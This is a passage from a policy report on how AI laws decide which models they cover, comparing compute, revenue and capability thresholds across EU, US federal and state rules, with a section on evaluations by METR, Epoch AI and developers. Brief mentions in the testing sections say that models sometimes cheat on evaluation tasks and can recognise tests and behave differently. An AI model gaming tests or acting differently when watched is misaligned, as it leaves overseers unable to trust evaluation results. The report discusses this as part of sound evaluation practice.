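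A company halfway through a training run could not have applied this definition with confidence. Section 4.2 therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions for deciding who had to report, and set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reporting duty formally concerned "potential" dual-use models, but while the interim rule applied, whether a company had to report a model depended on the number of operations used to train it, regardless of whether the model was useful for weapons.

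The duties were light. Companies had to tell the government what they were training or planning to train, how they protected the training process and the weights, who owned and held the weights, and how their models had performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behaviour. They did not need permission to train or release a model.

The order also had a hardware trigger. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre with fast enough connections, had to report its location and computing power. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the order's threshold for training runs, 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At 50% utilisation it would take a little over three weeks. The government would therefore have known where most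 of the machines capable of a reportable training run were, even if a developer had miscounted a run's operations or failed to report it.

The order's cloud computing provisions follow the same pattern. Commerce was to propose rules making US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Until Commerce determined which models had these capabilities, the order used a threshold of 10^26 operations on a cluster of the same size instead.

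President Donald Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The federal reporting threshold had lasted less than fifteen months. Three days later, another order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110.

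Nothing with a compute threshold replaced it. The main AI order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), targeted state AI laws, which the administration regarded as a burden on the industry, and set no threshold for models. Federal testing continued under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models, and the institute kept working with companies after the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such agreements need no trigger because they cover only companies that choose to sign.

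Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, amid growing concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination after consulting other officials. The definition does not depend on a model's parameters, operations or cost.

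Developers can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get early access. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authorizing compulsory licensing or advance clearance of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

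Order 14409 comes closer than Order 14110 to measuring what worries officials. It would cover only models that are very good at breaking into computers, whatever their size or training cost. Keeping the tests secret also prevents developers from training a model to do well or badly on them. But a company planning a training run has no number to compare its plans with, so it must build at least part of the model and then ask whether it is covered. Outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible or whether the agency applies it consistently. And because the trigger covers only cyber capabilities, the ability to help make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the order.

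### State laws and bills

The California Legislature's first attempt, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The definition also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

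The bill would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated, the bill would not have covered a model just above the compute threshold. The real threshold would have been about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is what $100 million buys at that price. If the computing available for a dollar doubles every two years, the threshold would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26 two years later without any amendment. This protects small developers, who would otherwise come into scope as chips got cheaper, but it also means that a model of any given size would eventually drop out of scope, however dangerous it was.

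SB 1047 imposed much heavier duties on developers whose models met its trigger than Order 14110 had. Before training, a developer needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

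Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting largely to its trigger. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. That is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but a weak reason to leave the large models unregulated as well.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and much lighter duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It replaces the cost condition with a second tier for "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

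| Duty under SB 53 | All frontier developers | Large ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model when deploying it | Yes | |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for new models | | Yes |
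| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | | Yes |

SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. The law sets no fine for a smaller company that violates it by failing to report an incident, although employees can sue over retaliation.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a company's models can do, although it is a good measure of whether the company can afford a compliance department. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product, and therefore no revenue, could train a model with well over 10^26 operations, use it only inside the company, and owe the state no summary of the risks. The legislature seems to have seen part of this problem. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more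 legislation may then be necessary.

SB 53 brings in capability at a later stage. In its framework, a large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies as a result. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or loss of control. The developer chooses the capability thresholds. The state can penalise it for ignoring its framework, but has no power under the law to order a stricter one.

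The California Department of Technology's yearly recommendations must cover the revenue tier as well as the compute threshold. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how easy the definition is to apply, and what thresholds federal law and international standards use. It must also match any federal definition that serves the same purpose. Order 14409's classified cyber test would be hard to match, since a state can hardly write a secret test into a public statute.

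New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in computing costs, much as SB 1047 had. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have included some student models that a count of operations alone misses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. Developers in New York must report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

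Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws because all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A rough threshold is more acceptable when it mainly triggers disclosure than when it determines whose models might be barred from release, as a similar threshold would have done under SB 1047.

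Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, defined a large developer by spending instead of training compute. A developer qualified if it spent at least $100 million on computing for foundation models over twelve months, including at least $5 million on a single model. Companies already track this spending for their accounts, and auditors know how to check it. Using total spending also prevents a company from staying out of scope by training many medium-sized models instead of one large one. But a developer with cheap electricity or discounted chips can do more training for the same money, so two companies with identical models could fall on different sides of the line. Like a revenue threshold, a spending threshold identifies companies, so a regulator still has to find out which of their models are dangerous.

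### Definitions and stand-ins

The numbers in the rules look more similar than their purposes. The next table separates the harm or ability each rule mentions from the test that determines whether the rule covers a model.

| Rule | What it is concerned with | What brings a model in | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities equal to the most advanced models, or equivalent impact | More than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
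| Order 14110 (revoked) | Strong performance at tasks that threaten security, the economy or health | More than 10^26 operations, as an interim rule | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Order 14409 (voluntary) | Advanced cyber capabilities | The result of a classified test | The NSA director, with other officials |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | A state agency, for the operations only |
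| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | More than 10^26 operations, with a higher tier above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, on yearly advice |

The EU Act and Order 14110 both openly used compute as a substitute for capability. Each has a definition that doesn't depend on the compute threshold, and each gave officials a way to replace the threshold without new legislation. The EU Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold doesn't meet the definition, and lets the Commission decide that a model below it does. Order 14110 had no such procedure. If Commerce had kept a compute-only test permanently, the order's definition in section 3(k) would have had little effect on who reported.

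California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition includes no capability test, so a developer can't get an exemption by proving that its model is harmless. This makes the law easier to apply, and its duties are modest enough to make the unfairness to developers of harmless models tolerable. But the threshold has to be right, because no other part of the definition can correct for a poorly chosen number.

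### What becomes of research

These rules impose duties on a company or other organisation when it trains a model, makes one available, or owns enough hardware to train one. Publishing a paper does not trigger those duties, even if the paper describes a better training method.

The EU states this protection most explicitly. Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the exclusion survived the July amendments. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the definition of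 a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

The EU AI Act excludes AI built solely for research because, according to *Recital 25*, the law should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research. The recital keeps other AI systems within the law even if scientists use them. For example, the developer of a commercial chatbot still has to comply with the law when a biology department subscribes to it. A company that builds a model for research and later sells it can no longer claim that research was the model's sole purpose.

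The EU AI Act's notification rule is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes development before release from the Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 operations, which may be months before the model is finished or released. The Commission favours early notice, since it tells developers to estimate their compute before pre-training starts. A developer that never intends to release its model has a stronger argument for not notifying the Commission.

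Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest case. On one legal reading, using a model inside the company counts as putting it into service, so the EU AI Act applies unless the model is solely for scientific research. A developer might, however, call all internal use research. Whether the Act covers internal use matters more as AI companies use their strongest models to write code and run experiments for months before anyone outside sees them. California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly by requiring large developers to report on its risks.

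American rules mostly protect researchers by setting the threshold high. Section 4.2 of Order 14110 had no exemption for research. It required only companies to report models, which left universities out, but it also required individuals and other organisations to report large clusters, so a university with a big enough data centre would have had to report it. SB 53 has no general research exemption either. A university that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, though hardly any could pay for it. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research.

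SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment, so a company can let independent researchers examine an unfinished model without first publishing a report on it.

The original transformer would not have triggered any of these rules. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is about 430,000 times the compute used to train it, and publishing the paper would not have been a trigger however large the model was. If a paper published tomorrow showed how to train a frontier model with a hundredth of the usual compute, no one would have to be notified of it either. The first duties would fall on a company that used the method in a training run above a threshold, and many companies could use it to get the model they wanted while staying below the threshold.

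## How a capability threshold is set and tested

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so it would still apply to a dangerous model trained with a hundredth of the usual compute. But a model's capabilities can't be determined from the compute used to train it, so someone has to decide which abilities are dangerous, find tests for them and judge the results. At present, that is mostly the company that built the model.

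### Risk, capability and compute

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability and compute thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation uses a risk threshold under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage with cyberattacks. Koessler and colleagues think risk is the right thing to measure in principle, because it concerns harm to people directly, but they consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision.

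Capability is easier to measure than risk and is a better guide to danger than compute, though still an imperfect one. A model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins, but the number of deaths would also depend on factors outside the model, such as whether the terrorists could get access to it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safeguards, including a pause if necessary. They would use compute thresholds only to identify models for closer scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler also argue, and risk estimates to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

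A company could derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If a regulator will accept another 0.01 a year from a new AI model, the model may at most double each group's chance. The capability threshold would then be the ability to double a beginner's success rate, which testers could look for. But if a hundred groups are trying, the expected number is already 0.1 a year, and the same limit allows the model to raise each group's chance by only a tenth. Nobody can be sure where the threshold belongs, because the number of groups is unknown.

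In 2024 companies mostly skipped this calculation. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be. It can also make a company's thresholds inconsistent, so that the company tolerates far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without having chosen to. Explicit risk limits would expose the inconsistency but would also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

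### From a harm to a test

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among those that have published safety frameworks. Each framework names the abilities the company tests for and explains how the results affect what it does next. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how its members run the tests.

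To set a capability threshold, developers and outside specialists first write out how an attack might happen, step by step, and look for the steps at which attackers would probably fail. If they conclude that most people who wanted to make a biological weapon would fail because they lack laboratory skills, the main concern is a model that can coach a beginner through laboratory work. A model that can only recite textbook biology is much less of a concern.

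The cheapest test compares the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. It might use LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, or WMDP, which tests knowledge related to weapons. If the new model scores consistently lower, the company can reasonably stop testing. This works for small or dated models, but it can't show that a model is safe if it outperforms all its predecessors, which is the most important case.

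For stronger models, a company can directly test the step that specialists believe stops attackers, for example by checking whether the model enables beginners to carry out laboratory procedures. If it doesn't, and the specialists are right, the obstacle to an attack remains. A threat simulation depends less on the specialists being right. Beginners attempt a safe imitation of a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without it, and the testers compare how many succeed. This comes closest to measuring the harm, but it needs more people and time, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

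In any test, the company has to elicit the model's best performance. A model that refuses to answer scores badly even if it could answer correctly. Testers check whether refusals caused low scores, rephrase questions, repeat runs and let the model reason step by step.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how it tests software skills in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first use a small practice set of tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools. They then run each task in a larger set six times, about a thousand runs in all, and look for runs in which the model cheated. The runs take a day in theory, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which makes reassuring results less reliable.

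Even careful testers miss some of what a model can do, and users may later find better prompts or attach new tools. A sensible company therefore adds a safety margin and acts before its tests show that a model has reached the threshold. The company can release a model well below the threshold with ordinary precautions. A model close to the threshold needs more testing or precautionary safeguards, and one above it should wait until adequate safeguards are in place.

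### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 illustrates how a threshold is set and tested. The company's framework set a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A model that crossed it would need stricter protection against misuse and theft.

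In one of several tests, Anthropic asked participants to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a model without its usual safeguards. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk, and that anything up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable.

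The model passed that test, but Anthropic concluded from all its evidence that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and released it with the stricter protections. These included automatic filters for conversations about such weapons and better security for the weights. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same day under the ordinary rules. That model had improved the score by a factor of only 1.7.

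The caution was justified, because the measurement was very rough. Anthropic gave both averages a margin of 13 percentage points. If the internet group's true figure was 38% and the Opus group's was 50%, the model improved scores by a factor of 1.3. If the figures were 12% and 76%, the factor was 6.3. That range includes both of Anthropic's cut-off points, so the trial could not determine whether the model was above or below either one. Writing a good plan is also much easier than carrying it out, so the model may well have been less dangerous than the decision implied. But a false positive did fairly little harm here, since customers still got the model.

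### Who sets the level and who decides

Under its own framework, a company chooses which dangerous abilities to test for, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and makes the decision, and it can also rewrite the framework.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, keeps much of that arrangement and adds supervision. Its safety and security chapter, meant for developers of models with systemic risk, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company then defines its own "risk tiers" for each. The tiers must be measurable and describe model capabilities, though the company can add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.

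The Code requires companies to describe a tier their models haven't yet reached. Otherwise, a company could describe only the levels its models had already passed, leaving nothing to trigger further safeguards. The company must also specify the safeguards for each tier, estimate when it expects to reach the next one and allow a safety margin for errors in its assessments. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Code doesn't define how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

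The company sends its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question its reasoning. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it helps companies meet are mandatory.

| Scheme | Who names the dangers | Who sets the level | Who decides whether a model has reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own framework | The company | The company | The company |
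| EU Code of Practice | The Code names four, and the company looks for others | The company | The company, subject to challenge by the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, through its definition of catastrophic risk | The large developer | The large developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | The president, who chose cyberattacks | Federal agencies | The director of the National Security Agency |

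The company that develops a model has the best access to it and the most to lose from a bad result. Outside evaluators can reduce that conflict of interest, but they depend on the company for access and sometimes for permission to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, an ability that several frameworks treat as dangerous. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

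METR could disclose that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it, but readers still had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Even people with access to the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The episode resembles the old debate about research papers, because the evidence needed to check a dangerous ability may itself be too sensitive to publish.

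### Tests that models outgrow

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can do half of everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

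By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's test could measure. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its tasks were long enough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) had already reported an estimate for one model that ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If a law had set a threshold at 24 hours, METR's test could not have shown whether that model exceeded it.

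METR responded with longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would go from 16 hours to 64 in a little over seven months, so a test that took half a year to build could be nearly too easy for the best models soon after its first use.

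Replacing tests is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

A test that has become too easy for a model can still show that the model has passed a low threshold, but not that it is safely below a higher one, which is what companies mostly need tests to show. For example, OpenAI recently tested GPT-6 Astra, without the safeguards customers would encounter, on whether it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model scored 100% on the test, ExploitBench, where OpenAI's previous best model had scored 78.5%. A perfect score doesn't show how far the model's abilities exceed what the test can measure.

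On a harder test, ExploitGym, the newer model scored 42.4% and the earlier one 30.3%, so the test could still measure improvement. OpenAI was also concerned that the models might have seen some of the old flaws in training, which would inflate their scores, so it built another version with flaws from June to August 2026. This is a reasonable but temporary fix, because later models may see the newer flaws in training too.

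Safety margins are hard to define on a scale like METR's. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all the same difficulty for AI, while longer tasks became steadily harder. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to five hours. A rule that required action at a tenth of the dangerous level would give a company far more warning in one part of the scale than in another.

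Abilities that involve judgement are the hardest to test. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations they asked models to design useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet within a year, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen from clearly below METR's standard for designing evaluations to borderline above it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such tasks to remain hard to establish. This is a serious gap for a company whose threshold concerns an AI that can do research by itself, because research includes choosing what to study.

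### High scores and real work

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its staff regularly perform, and Hong (2026) reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the staff tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

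In an earlier round in October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved a lot at this kind of work and OpenAI's barely improved, even though both had risen on the index.

Hong and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to the choice of tests, because benchmark developers prefer tasks that a computer can grade. Companies also sometimes train models to do well on the tests. Epoch's tasks require a model to work out what is being asked for, use several tools and handle the disorder of a real office.

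It would be wrong to treat one set of work tasks as the true measure of ability, because two tests of professional work can apparently rank the same models in opposite orders. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including biology, cybersecurity and finance. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite the model's poor results in software engineering.

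Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the usual scales greatly exaggerate what models can do. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison mixes neat tasks with messy ones and converts one scale into another, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The broader claim that benchmarks overstate what models can do is more credible, because OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real work from employees than on METR's original tasks.

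For some harms, capability tests probably produce mostly false alarms. A biological attack, for example, involves long, untidy work that benchmarks represent badly. But a model too unreliable for an employer, who needs it to work nearly every time, could still help a criminal break into a computer network, because the criminal can let it fail nine times and use the tenth attempt.

### Could a law use the Epoch Capabilities Index?

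If lawmakers want a single number for capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index is an obvious candidate. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and can compare models that took different tests. The method comes from school examinations, where it lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

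expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a fairly high α of 0.21, so a model rated 140 should score about 25% and one rated 150 about 72%. WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks, is equally difficult but has an α of 0.08, so the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

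Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a rating and a 90% interval. The calculation does not use compute, so a capable model trained with little compute would still rank by its scores.

The index would suit the EU AI Act quite well, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. A presumption covering every model within, say, ten points of the leader would follow that definition more closely than the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations does. Models would drop out of scope as better ones appeared, as the definition implies they should.

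An overall capability score would be much less suitable for a rule about a particular danger. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, rated GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A law against AI-assisted cyberattacks that set its threshold at an overall score of 165 would have covered Astra because it was good at mathematics and missed Fable, which was better at software engineering.

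Separate ratings for each field would help with that, and Epoch AI already publishes them for mathematics and software. An experimental version, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, rates every model on four abilities, on the grounds that a single scale can't explain all the scores. But researchers chose the components of the general index to track progress, and high scores on them are weak evidence that a model can help a beginner in a laboratory.

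Ratings can also change after a model's release. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, and by 11 November it listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points above Lee's figure. Such revisions are normal for a statistical estimate, but if a statute used the index, they could bring a company into scope months after it released a model, even if the company had changed nothing. A legislature could avoid this by freezing the list of benchmarks, but models would eventually score too high for those benchmarks to distinguish between them.

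A one-point difference on the index doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number". *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ: going from 115 to 130 isn't the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the size of the steps comes from the statistical model. A regulator could still use the index to rank models, but couldn't assume that a five-point gap below the threshold provides the same safety margin wherever the threshold is set.

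The index is produced by a private organisation, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists some scores that come from developers. A model needs at least four usable results to get a rating, so a company could stay off the index by keeping a model and its scores private. Anthropic has its own version with additional internal tests, but its ratings aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes about the group. A government that wanted to set a legal threshold would need to run the tests itself or appoint someone to run them.

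The index is therefore more promising as a replacement for the rough compute filter than as the test that decides on safeguards.

### Testing comes late

The main weakness of capability thresholds is that a company has to at least partly train a model to find out what it can do. By then, the company has spent money on training and has a strong reason to use the model. Thieves could also steal the weights, and employees may already be using the model for the company's own work.

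Companies can test unfinished models, but the results are hard to interpret. A model that has completed only pre-training may do badly on a benchmark because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tracking how well the model predicts scientific text during training, which can give an early indication of what it has learned.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a broader version of this in November 2026. AI companies would adopt common limits based on pre-training loss (the model's error in predicting text) and other measurements, and would cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is available during training and is a better guide to a model's quality than raw compute because it also reflects improvements in data and methods.

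Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 against o3's 149, although its lower loss should have made it the better model.

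Kaplan also warned that companies could change their loss figures by changing how they train or measure, and that a limit on loss might push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company calculates loss with its own code, so only the trends are comparable, and a government could hardly set one legal limit for all companies.

The better solution to the timing problem is to filter models by compute first and test them afterwards, as Heim and Koessler proposed and Koessler and colleagues also recommend. Nobody then has to predict a model's abilities, and security measures are in place before anyone knows whether they are needed.

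Dangerous models below the compute threshold could still go untested. Testing every model would prevent this, but small developers would lose the exemption that spares them the cost of testing.

### Someone still has to write the list

A capability threshold clearly fails the first of the five tests for a trigger, because a developer can't be sure in advance whether it will apply. It is better than a compute threshold at leaving out harmless models, provided that the capability test resembles the harm. Its success at catching dangerous models depends on how well the testers draw out a model's abilities and whether they are looking for the right ones.

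A capability threshold such as "able to help a beginner make a biological weapon" will describe a dangerous model in ten years as well as it does now, however cheap training becomes, but the tests for it may stay useful for only months. The developer is easy to identify and hold to rules, at least while it keeps control of the weights.

Choosing which abilities to test raises the scoping problem again. The early company frameworks that Koessler and colleagues examined covered persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The Frontier Model Forum's later summary of typical tests lists weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and says that some developers also test for deception, but omits persuasion. The EU Code still includes manipulation, while Order 14409 covers only cyberattacks. Reasonable people disagree about which harms are serious and plausible enough to test for.

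The judgement is still easier than reviewing a research paper like the one that introduced the transformer, because a tester has a finished model and a named harm, and can run an experiment. But a model with a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for can pass every test and be released with ordinary safeguards.

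## How better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold out of date

A compute threshold stays the same until somebody changes it, but developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, partly because of published research. A paper that shows how to get the same result with half the operations therefore changes which models the law covers.

### How fast the required compute falls

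Suppose that a capability takes C₀ operations today and that better methods divide this amount by g every year. After t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by g each year, the requirement falls to a tenth after log 10 / log g years. That is about 15 months at g = 6 and about 25 months at g = 3. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today (California's threshold) would then take 10^25 (the EU's threshold for systemic risk).

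| Years from now | Operations needed at g = 3 | Operations needed at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

At the faster rate, the compute needed for the capability would fall below 10^23 operations within four years. The European Commission uses that figure as its indicator for general-purpose models, which carry only the basic duties.

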